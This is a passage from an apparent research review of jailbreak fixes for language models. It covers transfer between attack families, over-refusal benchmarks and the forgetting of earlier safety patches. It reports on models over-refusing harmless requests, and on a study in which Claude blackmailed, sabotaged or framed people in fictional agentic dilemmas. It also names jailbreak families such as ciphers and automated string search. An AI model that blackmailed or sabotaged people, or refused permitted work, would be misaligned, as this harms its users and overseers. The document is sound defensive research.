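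Unlearning worked less well when there was no specific knowledge to remove. For example, a request for a persuasive but false article has many possible harmful answers with little in common. In a wider test, the method also performed poorly on subtle bias and on requests whose harm depends on context or policy.

This transfer came with more refusals of harmless requests that look harmful. The refusal rate on these requests rose from 4.0% to 29.6% on Llama, but only from 2.8% to 7.2% on Mistral. Another method, Circuit Breaker, changes the model's internal activity on harmful answers. It protected Llama about as well against these attacks and raised the refusal rate only to 5.2%, so broad resistance doesn't always require so many extra refusals.

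### How new the test attacks were

Whether a fix works on unseen attacks depends heavily on what counts as "unseen". *Rapid Response*, which reports some of the strongest results, expanded one example of each of six attack strategies into 1,000 variations and fine-tuned a filter model on them. The filter cut attack success more than 240-fold on new examples of the same strategies and more than 15-fold on an "out-of-distribution" set.

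That second set contained new versions of the same six strategies. For example, an attack that hid requests in a cipher used a different cipher, and one that filled a long prompt with examples of bad behavior used more examples. Real attackers adapt in this way, so the test is useful, but it measures transfer within an attack family. Because the defense had seen all six strategies, the result doesn't show whether learning to stop one helps to stop the others.

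The filter is separate from the chatbot, so the fix couldn't cause negative transfer inside the chatbot, although the filter could still block harmless requests. Another defense searched inputs for character patterns. It also did well on the strategies it had seen, with a more than 15-fold reduction from one example of each, but it lost much more of its effect on the new versions than the filter did. A character-based fix for one cipher can easily miss another cipher.

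Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, tested transfer between families more directly. Their defense also leaves the model's weights frozen. It selects 20% of the attention heads and learns to turn each one's output up or down depending on the prompt. They trained it on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts, varied the kind of harmful prompt, and tested it on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types. These are averages over five open models:

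| Harmful prompts in training | All nine types rejected | Repeated rewording rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 71.2% | 48.9% |
| Plain requests | 96.4% | 93.8% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Strings found by automated search | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| Five of each | 96.6% | 92.3% |

With so few examples, training on plain requests alone worked almost as well as training on all three kinds, and training on handwritten jailbreaks alone worked slightly better than training on all three. The models already refused most plain requests, so the defense may have strengthened a refusal mechanism that all the attacks have to get past. That would fit Jain and colleagues' finding that exaggerating the effect of existing safety training made a model more resistant to jailbreaks.

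Six of the nine attack types belong to one family, because they all use automated search to find a string of tokens that breaks the model. Repeated rewording is the best test of transfer in this set, because it works differently from everything in the training data.

These attacks were also made without the defense in place. When Obidov and colleagues ran two of them, string search and repeated rewording, directly against models defended with plain requests only, the models rejected 85.2% on average, compared with 94.7% for the ready-made versions of the same two attacks. The share of successful attacks therefore rose from about 5% to about 15%. The defense still helped, since the undefended models rejected only 59.2%, but tests with ready-made attacks overstated how well it transferred.

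The study also shows how damage to a model can be mistaken for transfer. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 30 mixed examples gave an average rejection rate of 96.1%, nearly the same as AttentionSwitch. But the fine-tuned models gave helpful replies to only 24.6% of harmless requests, and four of the five scored no better than guessing on MMLU. These results were unusually severe and came from a tiny training set, so they don't rule out transfer from fine-tuning in general.

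### Training on reasons

Anthropic found a similar difference between narrow and broad fixes for a problem other than jailbreaks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, from misbehaving in fictional ethical dilemmas. In these tests, the model is an agent with a goal it could pursue by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

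Training the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Training it on new answers in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice reduced the rate further. The best dataset of these answers cut it to about 3%, and a larger version with about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

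Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma produced an equally good test score, even though these conversations looked much less like the test. The resulting model also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas close to the test had improved the test score but not the results of held-out audits.

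The quality of the answers mattered at least as much as the choice of situations. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, training on different situations hardly improved the model, which still misbehaved 19% of the time.

We should be careful about applying this to jailbreaks. In the dilemmas, nobody is trying to trick the model into answering a forbidden question, and the model must recognize for itself that an available action is wrong. Kutasov and colleagues attributed the misbehavior to a broad gap in training. For a narrow problem, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak, they consider direct training on that problem sensible.

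In one experiment, the researchers took reinforcement learning tasks that mostly contained harmful requests or jailbreak attempts, and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The user requests stayed the same, and the tools didn't help answer them. The model then improved slightly but significantly faster on the ethical dilemmas. Varying the setting around a known attack may therefore help a fix transfer, even if the developer has no new attacks to add.

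It would be easy to test whether training on refusals that give reasons helps with jailbreaks too. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired all their past-tense examples with the same short refusal. A developer could train one model that way and another on refusals that explain what is harmful about each request, then compare the two models on attack families left out of both models' training.

A fix's effect on resistance to other attacks might depend on what the model learned beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave, before ordinary alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec their documents had discussed. A fix that transfers well to other attacks in one model could therefore transfer less well in another,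 even if the developer uses the same training examples.

### When a fix is likely to transfer

Transfer seems to depend more on whether two attacks require the same response than on whether they look alike. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues trained a model not to take on Hitler's identity when a prompt listed biographical facts about him. The model then took on none of 44 identities, although it had trained on only one. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well. The model had apparently learned to keep its own identity regardless of the facts in the prompt, which may be a drawback for users who want harmless role-play.

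A fix may not transfer from one attack to another even when the right response to both is the same. The researchers list the version of this attack that puts the facts after the question among the problems that no consistency method they tried could fix, so changing the position of the facts was enough to defeat the fixes.

For most pairs of jailbreak families, the right response to both attacks is to withhold the harmful answer, so positive transfer is more likely than it was between staying calm and resisting a false identity. Transfer is also more likely if the fix acts on something both attacks rely on, such as the harmful answer, than if it acts on the characters in a prompt. A fix that rewards the model for continuing to engage is more likely to weaken resistance to another attack, because that attack may exploit the continued engagement.

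To measure transfer, a developer can train on one attack family at a time and test on all the others and on harmless requests. With six families, this takes six patched models and a control, or 21 models if each run is repeated with three random seeds. A design that needs fewer models leaves out one family that works differently from the rest and trains on the other five. If the left-out family is another method of searching for strings, the test will probably make the fix look more general than it is.

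## Refusing harmless requests after a fix

A fix that seems to generalize widely may only have made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. This over-refusal was the main drawback of the past-tense fix and of BCT, and it is among the best-documented new failures caused by jailbreak fixes.

Some harmless requests contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. Others are framed like a jailbreak, such as a long role-play setup that ends with a request for a pasta recipe. Most have neither feature. A fix can affect these groups very differently, so an over-refusal rate is hard to interpret without a description of the requests used to measure it.

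### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of whether alarming words make models refuse harmless questions. It has 250 harmless questions, 25 for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games and the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 harmful counterparts, worded as similarly as possible, to catch models that answer everything.

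The researchers labeled the replies by hand, counting a reply as a full refusal if it didn't answer the question, even if it suggested an alternative. In a partial refusal, the model both refuses and answers, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time. The largest Llama 2 chat model, from 2023, fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partially refused another 21.6%. Removing its developer's system prompt cut these figures to 14% and 15.6%. Röttger and colleagues blamed lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

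Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated the test prompts for *OR-Bench* automatically. They had a model with few safety restrictions write harmful prompts and turn each into five harmless prompts that might still trigger a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, which left 80,000 prompts. The researchers also selected a hard subset of roughly 1,300 prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

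Refusal rates on the hard subset are high because its prompts were chosen from those that models refused, and some of those refusals may be right. Cui and colleagues estimate that less than 2% of the prompts that pass the vote are actually harmful, or up to about 1,400 of the 80,000. Models refuse harmful prompts much more often than harmless ones, so the hard subset would contain a higher share of these mislabeled prompts. If a fifth of them reached the hard subset, they would make up about a fifth of it.

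### Over-refusal in 2026 models

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran these tests and FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts, on six commercial models in August 2026. Each model answered each prompt once, and a reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed that it was one.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard subset | FalseReject |
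|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

On XSTest, 0.4% is one question. The test is now so easy that a developer who relied on it could miss a large rise in refusals of harder prompts.

The table includes only refusals that the models wrote themselves. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model refused. Training the model further would not remove those blocks, so a developer needs to record which part of the system refused. Searching for stock refusal phrases can also overcount refusals. Across all of Jordan's prompts, including harmful ones, that method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of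 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often began with a refusal phrase and then answered.

Over-refusal can be much worse in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Each set of three prompts described the same task but changed the target from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

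The researchers also calculated Youden's J, a measure of how much more often a model refuses the riskiest prompts than the harmless ones. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than earlier versions', with no improvement in detecting risky prompts. The measure assumes that a model should refuse the risky prompts, which is debatable because a scientist may want a protein that binds to a toxin in order to neutralize it.

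### Training on the hardest attacks

Gupta and colleagues' study of self-mined hardness shows how much over-refusal a jailbreak fix can cause and how much of it better training data can remove. They took the 2,388 attacks that had sometimes worked on Llama-3-8B, ranked them by success rate, and trained the model on the hardest half, meaning those that had worked most often. The easier half would have taught the model little, since about three quarters of those attacks had worked no more than three times in 64 tries.

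For comparison, they trained other versions of the model on a random half of the attacks or, as a control, on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts. The training data for the mixed versions also included harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. For each of these, they sampled four replies from the model and trained on one that wasn't a refusal, so the model was learning to give answers it could already produce.

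| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | ClearHarm requests that succeed | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 1.1% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 6.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Control, twice as many prompts | 13.6% | 8.1% | 30.5% | 5.5% |
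| Hardest attacks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 0.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training only on the hardest attacks stopped about four fifths of the WildJailbreak attacks that had previously succeeded, but the model then refused most of the harmless prompts that resemble attacks and nearly a third of the plain harmless prompts. Refusals of the look-alikes rose by 61 percentage points, compared with 10 in the control, where refusals of plain prompts barely rose. The attack examples therefore caused most of the over-refusal, which supports the middle whack-a-mole claim.

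The control also became less safe on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and doubling the number of prompts made it slightly worse. Almost none of these requests succeeded against the versions trained on attacks. The attack examples therefore seem to have prevented a loss of safety that further training would have caused. Comparing these versions only with the original model would mostly hide this benefit.

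Adding look-alikes greatly reduced over-refusal, but attacks succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often. The model trained on random attacks refused 30.0% of the look-alikes, about the same as the matching control. On a second set of look-alikes, from WildGuardMix, it refused 39.8% and the control refused 24.2%, so the attack examples still caused some over-refusal. Training on hard attacks gave better protection than training on random ones, but the model refused more look-alikes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the wider range of random attacks taught the model to make finer distinctions.

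The mixed versions were less successful against the attacks in WildGuardMix. The paper's text puts both well below the untrained model on all three safety tests, but in its table, WildGuardMix attacks succeeded 3.2% of the time on the untrained model, 2.9% after mixed training with hard attacks and 4.4% with random ones.

Over-refusal was worse in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Training on the hardest attacks made it refuse 90.0% of the look-alikes and 55.1% of the plain prompts, and mixing reduced these figures to 66.2% and 19.0%. Both models are from 2024 and belong to the same family. The researchers trained each version with a single random seed, so differences of a few points between versions could be chance, but the rise from 22.4% to 83.8% is much too large for that.

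### Counting refusals in a million requests

Whether such a fix is worthwhile depends on what share of requests are attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful attacks and 999,000 plain, harmless requests. If the rates for the 8B model applied, the mixed fix with hard attacks would prevent 1,000 × (0.115 − 0.051), or 64, harmful answers. It would also add 999,000 × (0.143 − 0.045), or about 98,000, needless refusals.

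| Training | Harmful answers prevented | Needless refusals added | Added refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest attacks | 94 | 275,000 | 2,900 |
| Hardest attacks and look-alikes | 64 | 98,000 | 1,500 |
| Random attacks and look-alikes | 36 | 122,000 | 3,400 |

The version that refused the fewest look-alikes (harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks) does worst here because it refused more plain requests than the other mixed version and stopped fewer attacks. This result would change only if look-alikes were common. If they made up 1% of harmless requests, the mixed fix with hard attacks would add about 2,700 refusals of look-alikes and about 97,000 refusals of plain requests.

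Fifteen hundred needless refusals might be acceptable if they prevent one answer with instructions for a weapon, but not if they prevent one rude joke. The ratio also depends on the share of requests that are attacks. If attacks made up a tenth of all requests, the same fix would add only about 14 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented.

Real traffic would almost certainly give different numbers. The plain prompts come from a dataset built for safety research, and the untrained model already refused 4.5% of them. Cui and colleagues note that prompts sampled from ordinary datasets produce very few refusals, so they had to construct their own. If a fix raised refusals of real harmless requests by only 0.1 percentage points, it would add about 1,000 refusals per million requests, or 16 for each harmful answer prevented.

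The estimate of prevented harm is uncertain too. Attackers can retry, so the fix may only delay some of the 64 harmful answers. Users can also reword a refused request, which takes time but may get them an answer.

To estimate how many more harmless requests a model will refuse in use after a fix, a developer has to replay a large sample of real requests through the versions from before and after it. If refusals rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, a sample of 1,000 harmless requests would contain about one refusal before the fix and two after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 100,000 requests, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and the rise would be clear.

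### Refusal and compliance across 21 models

In an early study of 32 models that are now old, Cui and colleagues found that the models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. We would expect this pattern if over-refusal were an unavoidable result of making models safer.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found no such pattern. They collected more than 7.1 million replies from 21 open models, many of them from 2023 and 2024, using four benchmarks. The correlation between a model's over-refusal rate and its rate of harmful answers was −0.03. Four models show how much the combinations varied on OR-Bench:

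| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two studies probably disagree partly because they define safety differently. Cui and colleagues counted a response to a harmful prompt as safe only if it was a refusal, so a model that refused almost anything would score high on both measures. Al Hasan and Biswas also counted harmless replies to harmful prompts as safe, such as a reply that corrects a hateful premise.

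The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With 21 models, it is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.46 to 0.41. The results from the study's two judges had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful answers, and measurement error tends to hide real relationships. The harmful prompts were also mostly plain requests and hate speech, not jailbreaks.

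Comparing different models can't show how training changes any one of them. Qwen-2.5-7B may have low rates of both errors because its developer used better data from the start. Gupta and colleagues' experiment changed the training of a single model, and the rate of one error clearly rose as the other fell.

The audit also found that models over-refuse some users more than others. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about social groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish. A developer who checks only the average refusal rate after a fix could miss a sharp rise in refusals for one group.

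### Safe completions

A developer can teach a model what a reply must not contain instead of which requests to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The paper illustrates the problem with training a model to either comply or refuse, as OpenAI had done with the earlier o3. That model fully answered a question about igniting fireworks material that was worded like an engineering problem, but refused a blunter question asking for the same details.

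Safe-completion training teaches three kinds of reply. The model answers harmless requests directly. If a full answer could be dangerous, it gives general information without the operational details. If even that would be unsafe, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative. In the reinforcement learning stage, a reply earns the reward

r = h × s

Here s and h are scores from 0 to 1 for safety and helpfulness, and minor safety violations get intermediate values of s. A reply can earn helpfulness by doing the task or by offering a useful alternative. Suppose a bare refusal and a refusal with good advice both score 1 for safety, but score 0.1 and 0.6 for helpfulness. Their rewards are then 0.1 and 0.6, while a detailed dangerous answer gets 0 however helpful it is. But under the ReSI rule, a bare refusal of a harmful request earns the full reward.

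Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches using two models that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four replies to each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, whose purpose was unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe replies were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale when the prompt had a clearly harmful purpose.

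People who compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts, without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, but those models differed in many other ways.

The safe-completion model was slightly less safe in one category, clearly harmful requests about illegal activity. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less severe, and they found that unsafe replies from safe-completion models tended to be less harmful. The reward allows this kind of failure because a very helpful reply with a minor violation, scoring 1 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, gets a higher reward than a perfectly safe reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness.

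The study doesn't establish how much safe completions reduce over-refusal. It reports no results on XSTest or OR-Bench, and its helpfulness scale gives three points out of four to a reply that offers a good alternative. XSTest would count the same reply to a harmless question as a full refusal. Someone who needed the answer still wouldn't have it, even if the reply was polite and informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a narrower method, which makes refusals more constructive without changing which requests the model refuses.

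### Whether the trade-off is inherent

A simple example helps show which part of the trade-off training can remove. In it, a language model gives every request a danger score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With the threshold at 1, the model refuses 16% of harmless requests and answers 16% of harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0 means it answers only about 2% of harmful requests but refuses half of the harmless ones.

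If training instead raised the average for harmful requests to 3, a threshold of 1 would cut harmful answers to 2% without increasing refusals of harmless requests. A fix can therefore move the threshold, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other, or widen the gap between the averages, which can reduce both.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that training can widen the gap. It covers six small reasoning models that were much less safe when they reasoned before answering. Its method, PreSafe, trains a model to decide, before it starts to reason, whether to refuse a request. A small classifier learns from a safer model which requests to refuse. Its predictions are then an additional training target for the reasoning model's internal activity as it reads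 the request.

Each model was tested on 500 ordinary requests and 313 harmful ones. After R2D, an earlier safety training method, the models refused 37% to 72% of the ordinary requests, compared with 7% to 14% after PreSafe. PreSafe raised Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmful requests from 74.0% to 97.1% and lowered its refusals of ordinary ones from 16.8% to 10.4%. Qwen3-8B also improved on both, but it refused only five fewer of the 500 ordinary requests. For the other four models, refusals of ordinary requests rose by 1 to 7 percentage points.

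With the bell-curve assumption, we can calculate the gap between the averages, in standard deviations, from published error rates. The Llama rows use WildJailbreak attacks and harmless look-alikes, and the DeepSeek rows use Chen and colleagues' harmful and ordinary requests.

| Model and training | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hardest attacks | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, hardest attacks and look-alikes | 2.0 | 1.7 |
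| Llama-3-8B, random attacks and look-alikes | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, R2D | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, PreSafe | 1.3 | 2.8 |

This calculation is rough, because real scores may not follow bell curves and a model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing, but the differences are large. R2D seems to have only moved the threshold. Training on hard attacks alone also moved the threshold, but it made the Llama model worse at telling attacks from look-alikes. PreSafe made the DeepSeek model much better at telling harmful requests from ordinary ones, although that distinction is easier than the Llama model's.

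Much of the over-refusal in the Llama experiment came from the choice of training data, because the pure and mixed versions used the same hard attacks and adding look-alikes recovered most of the lost gap. Still, none of these versions had a wider gap than the untrained model. The source of PreSafe's improvement is less clear, because Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately for attack success but not for over-refusal.

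Reducing jailbreaks and over-refusal may not require changing a model's weights. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adjusted models' internal activity while the models generated replies. They report that this method resisted jailbreaks better and caused less over-refusal than the seven other defenses they tested.

Better training can't remove the trade-off when a harmless user and a dangerous one send exactly the same words. A locksmith and a burglar may both ask how to open a particular lock, and a model with no other information about them can't distinguish the two. The developer has to decide how many locksmiths it is willing to turn away to stop one burglar. A safe completion eases the trade-off because the model can explain in general terms how the lock works, but the locksmith still doesn't get the full answer.

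## Losing earlier fixes and general ability

Fine-tuning can make a model over-refuse, meaning it turns down requests it could handle. A later update can also make the model forget an earlier fix, so that it answers harmful requests it had been taught to refuse. A third problem is capability regression, where the model still tries to answer but does worse than before at an ordinary skill, such as arithmetic or programming.

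An exam score can confuse capability regression with over-refusal, because a refused question counts as a wrong answer:

accuracy = (1 − refusal rate) × accuracy on the questions attempted

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test before a fix and 63% after. If it now refuses a tenth of the questions and still gets 70% of the rest right, over-refusal probably explains the whole loss. If it attempts every question, it has become worse at the subject. Adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data could reduce the refusals but probably wouldn't restore a lost skill, so developers should count refusals separately from wrong answers.

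### Three fixes in a row

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLM Like Software*, tested what happens to a model's first fix when more are added. Each fix is a learned prefix of 50 vectors that the model processes before every prompt as if they were tokens. The model's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the prefix until the model's replies resemble those of a safer model.

The researchers patched Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, first against toxic text, then gender bias, then harmful requests. To measure toxicity, they had the model continue each of 120 prompts 25 times and counted the prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

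| Version | Prompts with toxic output | Sentences with gendered words | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 100% | 66% | 10% |
| Toxicity fix alone | 43% | – | – |
| Trained in sequence | 85% | 18% | 94% |
| Stacked | 93% | 22% | 100% |
| Trained separately, then averaged | 99% | 56% | 8% |

Arif and colleagues measure forgetting as the score after later fixes minus the score right after the original fix. For the version trained in sequence, the score rose from 43% to 85%, so forgetting was 42 percentage points. The toxicity fix had lowered the score by 57 points, and only about a quarter of that benefit, 15 points, remained. The model handled harmful requests well, so a developer who tested only that newest fix would have called the update a success.

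Counting a prompt as toxic if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic is a strict test. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 43% would mean that about 2% of continuations were toxic, and 85% would mean about 7%. But a second measure also suggests that little of the fix survived. The toxicity score of each prompt's worst continuation averaged 0.84 with no fix and 0.71 after all three.

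Arif and colleagues conclude that training hard for refusals overwrote much of the toxicity fix. But they tested only one training order, so we can't tell whether the toxicity fix suffered because it came first or because toxicity is harder to suppress.

A model may forget less of an earlier fix when both fixes target jailbreaks. The toxicity fix taught the model to continue a sentence politely, while the last fix taught it to decline a request. Fixes for role-play and for encoded requests both teach the model to withhold a harmful answer, so they are less likely to conflict. A developer could test this by applying several jailbreak fixes in different orders and retesting every earlier fix after each step.

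### Keeping fixes in separate modules

One proposed way to prevent forgetting is to give each fix its own module, so that later training can't overwrite it. Arif and colleagues tested this in the stacked version in the table by freezing each finished prefix before training the next. The toxicity prefix never changed, but the toxic rate still rose to 93%, so freezing the earlier fixes didn't protect them. With one training run per version, the difference between 93% and 85% may not mean much.

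The fixes interfered because the model reads all the prefixes together. A later prefix changes the internal activity that an earlier one relied on, even if the earlier one stays the same. In a simpler test, Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxicity and one against gender bias, then joined them in both orders. Gendered words appeared in 34% of sentences with no fix and 0.8% with the bias prefix alone. With both prefixes, they appeared in 5.6% of sentences when the toxicity prefix came first and 28% when the bias prefix came first. The toxicity rate was zero in either order, so a developer checking only for toxicity would not have noticed the difference.

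Averaging separately trained prefixes worked worst. The numbers at the same position in two prefixes may be unrelated, so averaging them can produce a meaningless result. Arif and colleagues stress that the model with the averaged prefix handled 8% of harmful requests safely, compared with 10% for the unfixed model. With 77 test requests, that is a difference of one or two, so it is safer to conclude only that averaging removed the prefixes' benefit.

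Other ways of merging can keep more of a fix. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to be safe and then trained it on school math problems. After the math training, attacks succeeded 66.0% of the time. A merging method that keeps the larger of the two training stages' changes to each weight cut this to 16.0%, though several methods that don't merge models did much better.

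A developer can also try to make the modules act on different parts of the model's activity. A LoRA adapter adds BAa to a layer's output, where a is the incoming activity, so the matrix A determines which patterns the adapter responds to. O-LoRA (2023) trains each new adapter to respond to patterns at right angles to those of earlier adapters. A second adapter would then add nothing if the activity contained only the first adapter's patterns. The separation is incomplete because real activity contains both adapters' patterns, and a change in an early layer alters what every later layer receives.

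*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three open models on four ordinary tasks in turn. Averaged over the four stages, O-LoRA roughly halved attack success compared with plain fine-tuning, from 36.7% to 16.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 23.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. It raised average task accuracy from 54.2% to 58.8% on Qwen3-4B but lowered it from 59.1% to 55.7% on Qwen2.5-7B.

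If each fix is a separate module, the developer can remove a new one that causes trouble and get the previous model back exactly. Separate modules also avoid forgetting if each makes its own final decision, because adding a filter can't unblock a prompt that another filter blocks. However, false alarms accumulate. If each filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of the others, 20 filters together block about 2% of them.

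### Replay

The usual remedy for forgetting is replay, which means mixing old training examples into the new training. For example, a developer who fixed role-play attacks last month would include some of that training data when fixing attacks that use encoded requests this month.

Most research on replay and safety examines the loss of safety that Fraser and colleagues saw after ordinary fine-tuning. It doesn't test whether one safety fix erodes another or makes the model less able. The results are useful for choosing a replay method, but they don't show how often jailbreak fixes undo one another.

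Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions, one task after another. Averaged over all six possible task orders, the share of harmful requests that Mistral answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% by the end, and Llama's share rose from 5.8% to 33.5%.

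The order of the stages mattered. Llama answered 10.4% of harmful requests after the science-question stage when it came first, and 47.7% on average when it came last. A developer therefore can't assume that an update tested on one version of a model will be equally harmless on a later one.

The researchers then added 500 replay examples to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. There are two ways to learn from such examples. The model can train on the stored replies, as in ordinary fine-tuning, or it can learn to reproduce the original model's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities for the next token. Matching another model's outputs in this way is called distillation. The full loss is

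task loss + β × (loss on stored replies) + α × (squared difference from the original logits)

Setting α or β to zero turns off one part, so the researchers could measure what each part contributes. The table gives averages over three task orders. The harmless requests come from the hard subset of OR-Bench.

| Training | Mistral: harmful answered | Mistral: harmless refused | Llama: harmful answered | Llama: harmless refused |
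|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Distillation kept both models close to where they started, as people usually expect of replay. It also preserved their faults, so Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused about three quarters of the harmless ones. Training on stored replies made Mistral far safer than the original model. It therefore acted more like a new safety fix than a way of preserving an old one, and it caused the over-refusal that such fixes often bring. Switching the replay examples to an even mix of harmful and harmless requests helped somewhat, lowering over-refusal by 11 to 15 points in two task orders on Mistral but raising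 harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

Alssum and colleagues got a much better safety result from distillation. It kept attack success at 0.5% after the math training, and the model solved 22.0% of test problems, compared with 24.8% after plain fine-tuning. The results probably differ because the studies were preserving different models. Alssum and colleagues had just trained theirs on 10,000 safety examples, so copying it preserved good behavior, whereas Ruellan and Benavides-Prado were copying a Mistral model that answered half of the harmful requests.

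A small replay set can be enough to keep attack success low. When a tenth of the math data was harmful material, Alssum and colleagues held attack success to 2.3% with 250 safety examples and 3.5% with 50, compared with 76.7% for plain fine-tuning. Over-refusal was again a side effect, with the model refusing 14.4% of harmless requests instead of 1.3%.

Some methods need no stored examples. Elastic weight consolidation estimates how important each weight is to the old behavior and penalizes changes to the important ones. It adds

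Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

to the loss, where θᵢ is a weight, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This worked poorly for Alssum and colleagues, leaving attack success at 44.8% after the math training. Bach and colleagues had more success by choosing the new training examples carefully. For each example they calculated the size of its gradient, which shows how strongly it would change the weights, and kept the fifth closest to the median. Average attack success fell from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B.

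In the only result here on replay between safety fixes, Arif and colleagues mixed earlier examples into the training of their stacked prefixes, but the toxic rate still rose to 93%. They had no stacked version without replay, and this is one experiment with prefixes on an old model, so it doesn't rule out replay for jailbreak fixes that change the weights. But adding old examples may not preserve an old fix, so developers still need to test whether it works.

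### The safety tax

A loss of ability caused by safety training is often called a safety tax. Huang and colleagues used the term in 2025 to describe how safety training made reasoning models refuse harmful requests again but also made them worse at reasoning.

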